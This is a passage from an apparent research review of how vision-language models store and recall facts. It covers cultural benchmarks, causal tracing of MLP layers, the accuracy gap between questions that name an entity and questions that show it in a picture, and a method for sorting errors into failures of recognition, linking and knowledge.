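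GPT-5.2 scored only 44.6 when it had to recognise the same concepts in images, so missing facts are not the only problem. Larger models improved mainly on the text questions. From the 4-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the score for descriptions rose by 21 points and the score for recognition by less than 2. A larger model seems to retain more from its training text, but this does little to help it connect names to pictures.

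The gaps are uneven across regions. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CultureVLM*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions about concepts from 188 countries and regions. They attribute the weaker results for Africa and Asia to training data that are mostly in English and centred on Western cultures. These are some of their accuracy figures, in per cent:

| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | Americas |
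|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 55.6 | 53.8 | 57.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 76.6 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B after fine-tuning | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 91.9 |

The gap between the Americas and Asia was 9.5 points for LLaVA-1.5 but less than one point for GPT-4o. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on cultural questions nearly eliminated its gap. The fine-tuning data covered the same concepts as the test, though with different images, so it could have taught the model new concepts.

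Some of the improvement probably did not come from cultural knowledge. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 answered 51.2 per cent of the recognition questions correctly. After fine-tuning only on concepts from Oceania, it answered between 63.1 and 65.3 per cent correctly for each of the other continents. Liu and colleagues interpret such results as generalisation between related cultures, but pictures from Oceania can't teach a model the names of many African dishes. The model more likely became better at answering this type of question.

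Other benchmarks found similar disparities. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (2024), which covers 11 countries, found that models performed much better on North American cultures than on African-Islamic ones. Averages for a continent can hide differences between countries. In *Rice-VL* (2025), a benchmark for 11 Southeast Asian countries, models did worse on less represented countries such as Timor-Leste and Brunei. The benchmarks also have gaps. Only 65 of CulturalBind's 1,090 concepts come from its African regions, partly because it draws on Wikipedia and Wikidata, which cover those regions poorly. The least documented concepts may therefore be missing from both the training data and the tests.

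Some facts go out of date after someone writes them down. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a study of text-only models, represents a changing fact as a subject, a relation, an answer and a time. If someone shows a model a football club's badge and asks who manages the club, neither the badge nor the question gives a date. The model may answer with a former manager whose name appears more often in its training text than the current manager's.

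Captions can also be wrong. LongCat's developers matched each image in their interleaved data to the most similar passage of text and discarded pairs with low similarity scores. A filter like this can remove a caption about an unrelated subject, but it may keep a photograph of Mukden Palace labelled "Forbidden City", because the two palaces look alike. Machine-written questions add more errors. Human checkers found that the answers in the *CultureVLM* test set were correct for 96.5 per cent of the knowledge questions and 93.2 per cent of the questions about imagined scenes. They didn't check the much larger training set in the same way. If its error rate is similar, about one scene question in fifteen trains the model on a wrong answer.

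### MLP layers as a store of facts

In simplified form, an MLP layer, where many researchers think the backbone keeps its facts, calculates

MLP(h) = Σ_i σ(k_i · h) v_i

Here h is the vector for one token, each k_i is a learned "key", and each v_i is that key's "value". The function σ suppresses weak matches. The layer adds more of a value to the token's vector when h matches its key more closely. If h represents the name "Space Needle", for example, a match could add a value that makes "Seattle" a more likely answer. A single fact may involve many keys, and a single key may serve many facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the layer to a switchboard that connects thousands of features.

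*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) traces this account to work by Geva and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, and cites later studies that edited facts in MLP layers as strong evidence for it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes one such edit, in which Meng and colleagues made a text model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin instead of Paris. The model then wrote about passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence.

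Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, by which she means an internal structure that causes the model to behave in accordance with a fact without containing that fact in readable form. A correct answer alone doesn't show that such a structure exists, because different mechanisms can produce the same answer. Researchers have to intervene inside the model to see which parts affect its answer.

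### Causal tracing in three runs

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another. Meng and colleagues developed it for facts in text models. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adapted it to models that take images. One of their examples uses a photograph of the Space Needle in Seattle:

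- In the clean run, the model gets the photograph and the question "Which city is this building located in?" The researchers record the probability of "Seattle" and the model's internal values.
- In the corrupted run, they keep the photograph but replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The question no longer depends on the image, and the probability of "Seattle" should fall.
- In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but copy in the output of one layer, or a few neighbouring layers, from the clean run.

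The indirect effect of layer ℓ is the amount by which this copying raises the probability of the original answer:

IE(ℓ) = P_restored,ℓ(answer) − P_corrupted(answer)

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.80 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted one. If restoring layer 3 raises it to 0.60, that layer's indirect effect is 0.55. If restoring layer 20 raises it only to 0.07, that layer's indirect effect is 0.02. Researchers call layers with a large effect causal.

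### Early layers and late visual tokens

Basu and colleagues say they assembled a dataset of 9,700 factual questions about images, although the sizes they give for its three parts add up to about 7,700. Each question has a marked phrase, such as "this building", that refers to something in the picture. They studied LLaVA and a multimodal version of the small language model Phi-2.

The MLP layers with large effects were layers 1 to 4 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and layers 4 to 7 in its text-only counterpart, which received the same questions with the names written out. Restoring a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, whereas the text model needed about five restored at once. Basu and colleagues concluded that models retrieve facts from earlier layers when a question involves an image. The multimodal Phi-2 also relied on early layers.

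Basu and colleagues also measured how much the marked phrase drew on each visual token through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Most of the contribution came from a small group at the end of the sequence, roughly tokens 540 to 576 of LLaVA's 576. The researchers suggest that these tokens summarise the parts of the image relevant to the question. However, all 576 tokens form a 24 by 24 grid in reading order, so the last 36 represent the bottom row and a half of the picture and are closest to the question in the sequence. The attention measurements alone can't show whether the model uses these tokens for their content or their position.

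A more serious problem is that the corrupted run changes only the words, not the image. The trace therefore reflects the difference between "this building" and "Taj Mahal", and the early layers may matter because they process those words. Basu and colleagues chose this method because the usual one, adding random noise to the input vectors, did not work. With noise on hundreds of visual tokens, restoring even ten layers at a time didn't recover the answer.

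### Changing the picture

Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, studied a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B that had learned facts about particular people through fine-tuning. To trace recall from a face, they kept a question such as "Where does this person live?" and replaced the photograph with one of somebody else. To trace recall from a name, they replaced the written name. They scored the whole answer by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens, because a city or an occupation may take several tokens.

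| Study | Model | What changed in the corrupted run | MLP layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA 7B | phrase referring to the image | 1–4 |
| Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | written name | 0–5 |
| Ko and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 7B | photograph | 7–12 |

When the photograph changed, the largest effects appeared at the positions of the visual tokens, several layers later than in the 2024 study. When the written name changed, the largest effects appeared in almost the same early layers as in 2024. This supports the suspicion that the 2024 study mostly traced the effect of the words. The comparison isn't exact, because one study used people the model had learned about through fine-tuning and the other used buildings, films and general knowledge. Still, the result for photographs contradicts any general claim that visual questions draw on earlier layers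 than written ones.

Both studies found that MLP layers matter for retrieving the fact and that attention in later layers carries information to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Work on text models supports this pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including two that don't generate text strictly from left to right. All four had an early site at the last token of the subject's name, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer, mainly in attention.

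The exact location depends on the form of the prompt. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest effects in earlier layers when a prompt gave a rule as a formula or description, and in middle layers when it gave a specific instance. Components outside the backbone may also be involved. In models that take speech input, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found effects in both the audio encoder and the backbone's MLP layers.

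### Why a causal layer may not be where the fact is stored

A large indirect effect shows that a layer's output contains information that helps produce the answer, but that information may have come from somewhere else. Suppose an early layer identifies "this building" as the Space Needle, and a later layer supplies "Seattle". Copying the early layer's output into the corrupted run would restore the building's identity, and the later layer could then supply the city as usual. The early layer would have a large effect even though it holds no information about Seattle, so the trace alone can't distinguish entity recognition from factual recall.

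Ko and colleagues recognised this weakness in their tracing results, so they tested storage by moving weights instead of temporary values. They copied MLP weights from the model that had learned about the people into the original model, which had not. If those layers had only passed information along, the transplant should have made little difference. Transplanting the MLP weights alone produced about 80 per cent of the improvement from transplanting both MLP and attention weights, while attention weights alone produced 58 per cent. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so the contributions overlap. The MLP layers that added most were layers 8 to 15, which partly match the layers identified by changing the photograph.

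This is better evidence of storage than tracing alone, but it concerns facts the model learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Facts from pretraining, which may have appeared in the training data thousands of times in different contexts, could be spread more widely across the model.

Research on text models suggests that factual recall is distributed across layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a model needs to recall a fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They passed the representation of "Angela Merkel" through only selected layers, and in the skipped layers they used values from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

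Hochman and colleagues tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Recall usually required several layers, often non-adjacent ones. A third of the paths in Llama and more than three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer. For over 80 per cent of the facts, they also found an alternative path through a different set of layers. They call the idea that specific MLP layers hold specific facts "simplistic and misleading".

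Their findings could explain why tracing is a poor guide to editing. Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that the best layers for changing a fact in a text model are often not the ones that tracing identifies. Basu and colleagues had the most success editing an early, causal layer with their own method, MultEdit, but editing other layers also worked to some extent. If recall involves several steps, changing any necessary step can change the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there. Conversely, a layer can hold a usable copy of a fact and still seem unimportant because a backup path supplies the answer. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models normally use these backup paths or only do so when researchers interfere with the main one.

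## Why can a model know a fact in words and miss it from a picture?

A language model that reads "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?" may answer "Argentina". A vision-language model with the same backbone may get the country wrong when given only a photograph of the glacier, even though it can name the glacier when asked. Venhoff and colleagues use this example to explain what they call the two-hop problem. The written question needs only factual recall, but with the photograph the model has to recognise the glacier and then find the country, both before it produces the first word of its answer.

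A model can recognise an entity in a picture and recall a fact about it when given its name, but fail when it has to do both. To measure how often this happens, three research groups compared answers about named and pictured entities. They left out the pictures that a model could not identify, since wrong facts about those are unsurprising.

### Measuring the gap

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, built PopVQA, a dataset of 15,395 entities with an image of each. Almost two thirds are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and brand logos. The researchers chose entities whose Wikipedia pages get many views, so that models were likely to have learned about them, and used Wikidata records to write at least two questions about each. Every question has two forms, such as "Who is the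 spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" They first had each model name the subject of every image, then scored it only on the entities it named correctly.

| Model | Entities identified | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
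| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Each row compares a model with itself on the same entities, so neither poor recognition nor missing knowledge can easily explain the difference. Comparisons between rows are less reliable because Qwen2-VL identified more than three times as many entities as LLaVA-1.5 7B, probably including more obscure ones, which would make its questions harder. The test is also narrow, since LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores cover only the 6 per cent of entities it identified.

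When a question asked for someone's spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture. One would expect this from a model that identified the person but had too little processing left to recall the relative. Pictures did occasionally help. For example, a photograph of an athlete in a French national team shirt suggests that the athlete speaks French, which the name alone may not.

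Venhoff and colleagues compared each vision-language model with the text-only model it came from. They took images from Wikipedia and had GPT-4.1 write 15,000 questions about them. As in the PopVQA test, a question counted only if the vision-language model could name the entity. Testing continued until each model had answered 1,000 such questions, and the text model answered the same ones with the name written out. Native models have no separate backbone, so there the comparison is between the same model with a name and with a picture. These are nine of the fourteen results:

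| Model | Type | Correct with the name | Correct with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | adapter | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | adapter | 41% | 23% |
| Pixtral 12B | adapter | 41% | 36% |
| Pixtral Large 124B | adapter | 68% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | adapter | 30% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | adapter | 49% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | cross-attention | 36% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | native | 77% | 73% |
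| Gemma 3 12B | native | 40% | 40% |

Eleven of the fourteen models did worse with the picture. Four of those declines were only two to four points, which could be partly or wholly due to chance in a test of 1,000 questions. The large declines were all in adapter-based models, mostly from the LLaVA family.

Training on images changes a model's backbone and may make it forget facts, so a lower score than the original backbone's could reflect forgetting rather than difficulty with pictures. The PopVQA results suggest that forgetting plays a small part. Cohen and colleagues tested the same vision-language model with names and with pictures, so forgetting would lower both scores. LLaVA-1.5 7B still lost 39 per cent of its accuracy when a picture replaced the name, close to the 37 per cent loss in Venhoff and colleagues' comparison with the original backbone. For LLaVA-MORE, the corresponding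 losses were 43 and 44 per cent.

### A larger gap, and a problem with the filter

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference. The study tested seven models on landmarks, dishes, everyday objects and handwritten digits. In the text condition, the model received a question that named the entity, such as Stonehenge, along with a meaningless image, such as random pixels. In the visual condition, it received a picture of the entity and a question that referred to it without naming it. The models answered 84.7 per cent of questions correctly in the text condition and 42.1 per cent in the visual condition. When answers had to match the reference exactly, the scores fell to 52.9 and 23.9 per cent, but the ratio between them stayed about the same.

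Before the test, Ashok and colleagues removed three kinds of question for each model: those where it couldn't identify the entity, those it could answer from the wording without a useful image, and those it got wrong when given both the picture and the name. The last filter was meant to ensure that the model knew the fact. But it used the same wording as the text condition, so it kept only questions the model could already answer in that form.

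Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from names and 60 from pictures, but only 45 questions are in both groups. If researchers keep only the 60 it answered correctly from names, its score becomes 100 per cent with names and 75 per cent with pictures (45 out of 60). The filter has created a 25-point gap, even though the model did equally well with both on the full set. Filtering probably didn't create all of the 43-point gap that Ashok and colleagues found, since that would require very unstable answers, but it must have widened the gap.

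Some questions also stop making sense when a picture replaces the entity's name. One published example is "Which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska?", where the entity is "road" and the answer is the Dalton Highway. If the question instead refers to "the object in the image" and the picture shows some other road, even a person would struggle to understand it.

Models solved 98.7 per cent of sums such as "5 + 17 =" when they were written as text, but only 31.3 per cent when the 5 was a picture of a handwritten digit, even though they could read the digit. Addition doesn't require a stored fact about a particular entity, so the difficulty seems to extend beyond factual recall to other uses of something the model has recognised in an image.

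### Does a larger model close the gap?

Ashok and colleagues argue that scaling won't solve the problem, because every model they tested lost more than half its accuracy. But GPT-4o, one of those models, lost only four points out of 77 in Venhoff and colleagues' benchmark. Since the model was the same, the filter and the choice of questions are more likely causes of the difference.

Making a model larger does not seem to be enough to close the gap. Pixtral Large has ten times as many parameters as Pixtral 12B, but its score fell by 12 points, compared with 5 for the smaller model. The amount and type of training on images may matter more. Qwen2.5-VL is adapter-based, like LLaVA, but its developers trained it on over four trillion tokens of multimodal data, and both versions were nearly as accurate as their backbones or more accurate. Gemma 3, which trained on images from the start, lost no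 accuracy at either 12 or 27 billion parameters. No experiment has varied size, architecture and training separately, so it is unclear which of the differences between these models and LLaVA closed the gap.

In another set of results, the gap seems to grow with model size. Nikandrou and colleagues asked the detailed questions in CulturalBind both with names and with pictures in their place. The gap was 8.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL (32.4 with names, 23.9 with pictures) and 19.0 points for the 32-billion-parameter version (47.1 and 28.1). GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, at 27.5 points (67.7 and 40.2).

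These scores include pictures that the models could not identify, and recognition failures alone are enough to explain the difference. If GPT-5.2 answered questions about the 44.6 per cent of concepts it recognised as well as it did when the concepts were named, and got everything else wrong, it would score about 30 (0.446 × 67.7). It actually scored 10 points higher, perhaps because phrases such as "this wind instrument" helped it. It may also have known more about the concepts it recognised, so there could still be some loss after recognition, but the published averages can be explained without any. The gap grew with model size because recognition lagged behind factual knowledge.

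### Too late for the early layers

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss after recognition to the order of a model's layers. In text models, recall begins in the early MLP layers, at the entity's name. The words "Perito Moreno Glacier" are present from the first layer, so the early layers can start processing them immediately. With a photograph, the backbone may not identify the glacier until the middle layers. The vectors pass through the layers in a fixed order, so if the identity emerges at layer 16, layer 3 can no longer use it to recall the facts about Argentina.

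They tested this in three LLaVA models with large gaps and in two models with small ones, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. To find the layers that mattered for recall, they used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Activation patching copies values between runs one layer at a time, and attribution patching estimates the effect of each copy from gradients, which measure how much a small change in an internal value would change the output.

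For each model, the researchers took 100 questions it had answered correctly and ran them twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the vectors for the entity's name or image. They then gave each MLP and attention block ℓ a score for every token t:

a_ℓ(t) = | Σ_d G_ℓ(t, d) · (H_clean,ℓ(t, d) − H_noisy,ℓ(t, d)) |

H is the block's output in each run, and d is the number of entries in the output vector. G is the gradient of the difference between the two runs' predictions. A block gets a high score if the noise changed its output and that change affected the prediction. The vertical bars remove the sign, so the score doesn't show whether the block helped or hindered the answer.

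All the text models had high scores in the early layers at the entity's name and in the middle-to-late layers at the last token of the prompt. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL showed the same pattern with images. The LLaVA models had high scores only in the middle-to-late layers, as if the early part of the recall process had not started.

If a model misses a fact because its early layers don't produce the output they would for a name, supplying that output should help. For each LLaVA model, Venhoff and colleagues chose 100 questions that it had answered wrongly from a picture but that its original backbone had answered correctly from a name. They copied the output of the backbone's early MLP layers for the name into the same layers of the vision-language model. A picture has no tokens that correspond to "Perito", "Moreno" and "Glacier", so they used gradients to choose the position where the copy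 would most push the model towards the backbone's answer. This recovered 35 per cent of the lost accuracy on average, compared with 16 per cent when they copied the same values to random positions.

The result shows that the early layers' output helps a model that lacks it, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. The researchers chose the position knowing the backbone's answer, and they chose the best-performing range of layers for the published figure. A stricter control would have used the same procedure to insert values from an unrelated entity. The copied output may also already contain "Argentina", in which case the test shows that giving a model part of the answer helps it answer.

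Back-patching tests more directly whether the model recognises an entity too late. It copies the model's own image vectors from later layers into earlier ones, so that the early layers can process the entity again after the model has recognised it. If late recognition were the only problem, this should work well, but it recovered just 13 per cent, slightly less than random placement of the backbone's values. The copied vectors came from layers 6 to 16 in the two smaller models, so some may not yet have contained a complete identity. Even so, the weak result counts against the simplest version of the theory.

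In the last test, Venhoff and colleagues took 2,500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes and paired each with a factual question. At every layer, they trained a separate probe to predict the class from the vectors for the question's words. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, they did well throughout. These results show when the pictured object's identity reaches the question's words. The visual tokens could contain it earlier, because the probes did not use the image's vectors.

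### Recognised early, still not recalled

Cohen and colleagues tested this by keeping the vectors for the visual tokens fixed from a chosen layer up to layer 20, while the other tokens could still attend to them. If recognition required further processing of the image in those layers, the model would no longer be able to name the entity. When the tokens were frozen as they entered the backbone, the SigLIP version of LLaVA-MORE could still identify almost half of the entities, and the CLIP version over 30 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 7B needed more layers of image processing.

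To test whether earlier recognition leads to better recall, Cohen and colleagues split the entities into those that the two LLaVA-MORE models could identify using only the first five layers and those that needed more processing. If late recognition caused the gap between scores with names and scores with pictures, the gap should have been smaller for the early group. It was slightly larger, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with CLIP and 18.3 against 17.0 with SigLIP. The models did score higher on the early group with both names and pictures, probably because they recognise entities sooner when they have learned more about them.

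Another experiment suggests where the delay might be. The researchers ran a model on two pictures, such as one of the basketball player LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo, and at a chosen layer replaced the visual tokens of one run with those of the other. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a swap up to layer 14 always made the model name the new entity, even though by layer 14 the question's tokens had attended to the old image for 13 layers. Swaps usually failed to change the answer only after about layer 20. Most of the image information used to answer the question seems to reach the question's tokens in the middle layers, even when the entity's identity was available earlier. The test can't rule out that some information moves earlier and is overwritten by information from the new image.

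Visual tokens may also enter the backbone in a form that its early layers can't use. Venhoff and colleagues compared visual tokens with the word vectors that a text model receives as input, and found almost no similarity. *LatentLens* (2026) instead compared them with the vectors that text has at each layer inside the backbone. In six vision-language models, visual tokens entering the first layer most resembled text at later layers, often the middle ones. The early layers may therefore not start the fact lookup that they perform on a written name, because the tokens resemble text that those layers have already processed. In Qwen2-VL, which lost only 4.3 points on PopVQA, the closest match was text at layer 4. One model is weak evidence for a link, but the result fits the idea that extensive training on images makes visual tokens easier for the early layers to use.

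Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, support the idea of late recognition with a different task. They gave models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and then asked about the entity by name or with a picture. They used only entities that each model could recognise and facts that it could recall. When the false statement was about a building's country and the question named the building, Gemma 3 12B usually accepted the statement and gave the true country only 2 per cent of the time. When the question used a picture instead, it gave the true country 83 per cent of the time. They argue that the model connects a written name to the false statement early enough to suppress the stored fact, but connects a picture to the statement too late to do so.

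When Paraselli and colleagues moved image vectors from later layers to the first one, the models gave the stored fact much less often and behaved almost as they did with names. This happened in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the same two models in which Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition. The two studies' tests may differ in difficulty, since telling apart 50 ImageNet classes requires less detail than recognising a particular building or painting. Faster recognition could explain why the stored fact appeared less often, but so could damaged recall, which would make the models fall back on the false statement. Paraselli and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish the two.

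### Why two studies of LLaVA disagree

Basu and colleagues found that the early MLP layers of LLaVA had the largest effect on answers about images, but Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA fails to use those layers. The two teams disrupted the input in different ways.

Basu and colleagues changed only the wording of the question, so their result may mostly reflect how the early layers process those words. Venhoff and colleagues kept the question the same and added noise to the image, so their scores reflect the loss of visual information, which is closer to the two-hop problem.

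Neither group found evidence that LLaVA's early layers retrieve facts from the image when they added noise to it. Basu and colleagues found no important layers at all with this test. Venhoff and colleagues found important later layers, perhaps because they adjusted the noise for each model so that it changed the answer without destroying the output. Their gradient method can also detect small contributions from many blocks, whereas Basu and colleagues' test detects layers only if restoring a few of them brings back the answer.

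Neither result settles what happens at the visual tokens. Ko and colleagues found strong effects there in layers 7 to 12 when they replaced the whole photograph. Venhoff and colleagues did not find strong effects there. Ko and colleagues taught their model its facts by fine-tuning, which may have created a path from image to fact that the ordinary model lacks. Replacing photographs in a test of facts learned in pretraining would show whether the ordinary model has this path.

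### Recognition in the models of 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier that answer immediately. Many current models first write a long chain of thought, where they may name the entity and can then recall facts about it from text. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of these models: Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. It used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark that asks for facts about pictured entities, and kept those where recognition failed.

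A judge model, GPT-6 Luna, checked the reasoning behind each wrong answer and found that the tested model had identified the wrong entity in 76.3 per cent of cases. When Min and colleagues replaced the picture with the entity's name, the models answered 84.9 per cent of those questions correctly, so naming the entity fixed about 65 per cent of all the errors (0.763 × 0.849). The other 23.7 per cent of errors occurred after correct recognition, and some of those must involve facts the models lacked. Failure to connect a recognised entity with a known fact, which the earlier studies set out to explain, can therefore account for at most about a quarter of these models' errors.

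Recognition can depend on recall. Min and colleagues studied pictures that a model identified correctly in some attempts but not others, which showed that it had learned enough to succeed. In failed attempts, they inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the first wrong name. A sentence describing a distinctive detail, such as the keys that traditionally identify Saint Peter in paintings, raised the success rate by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing. A general description of the picture raised it by 2.1 points. Inserting a distinctive detail after the model had written a wrong name still raised it by 7.2 points.

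The effect is this large partly because Min and colleagues kept only details from which GPT-6 Luna could name the entity without seeing the picture, so each inserted sentence was a strong hint. But the models could have found the same details in the image. In these cases the name was in the model's parametric knowledge, and the model had failed to notice or use the part of the picture that would have led to it.

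Recognition isn't the main obstacle for every kind of question. *GraphSeer* (2026), which describes a system for finding related entities in linked records, tested Qwen3.5 27B on two sets of 500 questions about pictured entities. The model could name the entity in 35 per cent of one set and 47 per cent of the other, but only 6 and 11 per cent of its answers from the photograph matched the reference. Giving it the name raised these scores to 8 and 14 per cent. Most of the ViQuAE errors disappeared once the model had a name, but here it usually lacked the answer even with the name. Adding other recorded facts about the entity raised the scores to 15 and 22 per cent.

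## How can one tell whether seeing, linking or knowing failed?

When a model places Mukden Palace in Beijing, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the palace, failed to connect it with its city, or never learned which city it is in. In July 2026 Vo and colleagues published a way to sort such errors by asking the same model further questions. They call this an attribution tree because each result determines which test comes next.

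### One wrong answer, four tests

Suppose a model sees a clear photograph of the palace, reads "Which city is this place in?" and answers "Beijing".

The tree starts with recognition. The researchers ask "Is the place in the image Mukden Palace?" and repeat the question with the names of three other landmarks. The model passes only if it answers yes to the true name and no to the other three, so random answers would pass one time in 16. The wrong names always come from the same category as the true one, for example other mammals if the image shows a mammal, so they are not too easy to reject. If the model fails, the researchers label the error "unknown entity" and stop testing.

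A model can also fail to recognise something because the picture is poor. The datasets contain mostly clear pictures, so Vo and colleagues took images that a model had recognised and degraded them with blur, noise, compression and lower resolution, in four steps of increasing severity. They counted the first version in which the model no longer accepted the true name as a "visual-evidence failure". This test needs a clear copy of the same picture, so it can't be used when only a poor one exists.

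If the model recognises the palace in the clear photograph but its original answer was wrong ("Beijing"), the researchers ask "Which city is Mukden Palace in?" with the photograph still in view. If the model now answers "Shenyang", the error is an "unrecallable fact", because naming the palace corrected it. If the model answers "Beijing" again, the error is an "unknown fact".

### How the errors divide

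Vo and colleagues applied the tree to four open models, from the Gemma, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama families. They used PopVQA, the dataset of questions about well-known entities, and the part of Encyclopedic VQA that covers plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection. They removed yes/no questions, questions that offered a choice, and any question that at least one model could answer from a blank white image. This left 4,863 PopVQA questions and 2,116 iNaturalist questions.

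The table gives the range across the four models, as a percentage of all questions. It leaves out the artificially damaged images.

| Outcome | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Unrecallable fact | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |
| Unknown entity | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Correct answer (best model only) | 34.9 | 20.8 |

Unknown facts accounted for roughly half of the failures on PopVQA and more than half on iNaturalist. Unknown entities accounted for at most about 31 per cent on either set.

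Min and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their reasoning models, where most errors followed a misidentification. The two studies used different models and questions, and also different standards for recognition. Min and colleagues' models had to identify the entity themselves, while Vo and colleagues' models only had to accept or reject names, which is much easier. When Cohen and colleagues asked for names directly, Qwen2-VL identified about 20 per cent of the entities in PopVQA, whereas Vo and colleagues' models passed the yes/no test on 77 to 91 per cent of their PopVQA questions.

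A model might accept the name "Mukden Palace", reject the names of three unrelated landmarks, and still answer "Forbidden City" when asked to name the building. If it gives the right city when the question names the palace, the tree classifies its error as an unrecallable fact, even though the model never identified the palace unaided. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the recognition test with too coarse an idea of the entity, so some of their "linking" failures are probably failures of recognition.

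The order of the tests also matters, because a model can get a fact right without identifying the entity. In Min and colleagues' tests on ViQuAE, Qwen3.5 9B gave the right fact 55.9 per cent of the time but the right name only 41.6 per cent, so at least 14 per cent of its answers were correct without a correct name. The tree would label these cases "unknown entity" before anyone checked the answer.

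### What "unknown fact" means

Some facts may be counted as unknown because of grading errors. One iNaturalist question asks what the horse lubber grasshopper uses, besides chemicals, to ward off predators, and the reference answer is "visual and auditory elements". A reply of "bright colours and hissing" might be correct but still be marked wrong. When a reply didn't match the reference answer exactly, Llama 3 8B, a small language model, judged it. The blank-image filter also makes the questions harder, because it removes facts that a model can guess from the question's wording.

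A model that fails a fairly graded question may still have the fact in its parametric knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues studied this in text models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model stores a fact, they gave it the part of the article leading up to the fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, with two wordings in each direction, such as where Oasis played its first gig and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to answer the first question but not the second.

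GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. The criteria widen this gap, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. Even so, the result makes one failed question weaker evidence that a model lacks the fact. This may apply less to the models in the attribution study, since Calderon and colleagues also found that smaller models store fewer facts.

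Vo and colleagues say that their labels summarise behaviour under the tests and don't establish what the weights contain. Changing a question's wording can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to recognition. The tree counts errors that disappear when the name replaces the reference to the picture, but not correct answers that become wrong after the same change. The share of unrecallable facts is therefore not a net measure of how much pictures hinder recall.

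### Predicting the failure before the answer

These tests require the correct name and answer, which a user normally doesn't have. Vo and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict the result of each test from the model's internal values before it writes anything. The most useful values came from the last visual token for questions about the image, and from the last eight tokens of the prompt for questions about the fact.

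They measured the probes by PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking scores 100. A random one scores roughly the percentage of examples in the class the probe is meant to detect, so each score has to be compared with its own baseline. The last column shows how probes trained only on PopVQA performed on iNaturalist.

| Decision | Best probe | Random ranking | PopVQA probe on iNaturalist |
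|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised or not | 86.7 | 74.5 | 74.7 |
| Unknown entity or damaged image | 97.0 | 31.4 | 84.9 |
| Right or wrong after recognition | 62.7 | 29.6 | 51.9 |
| Unknown or unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

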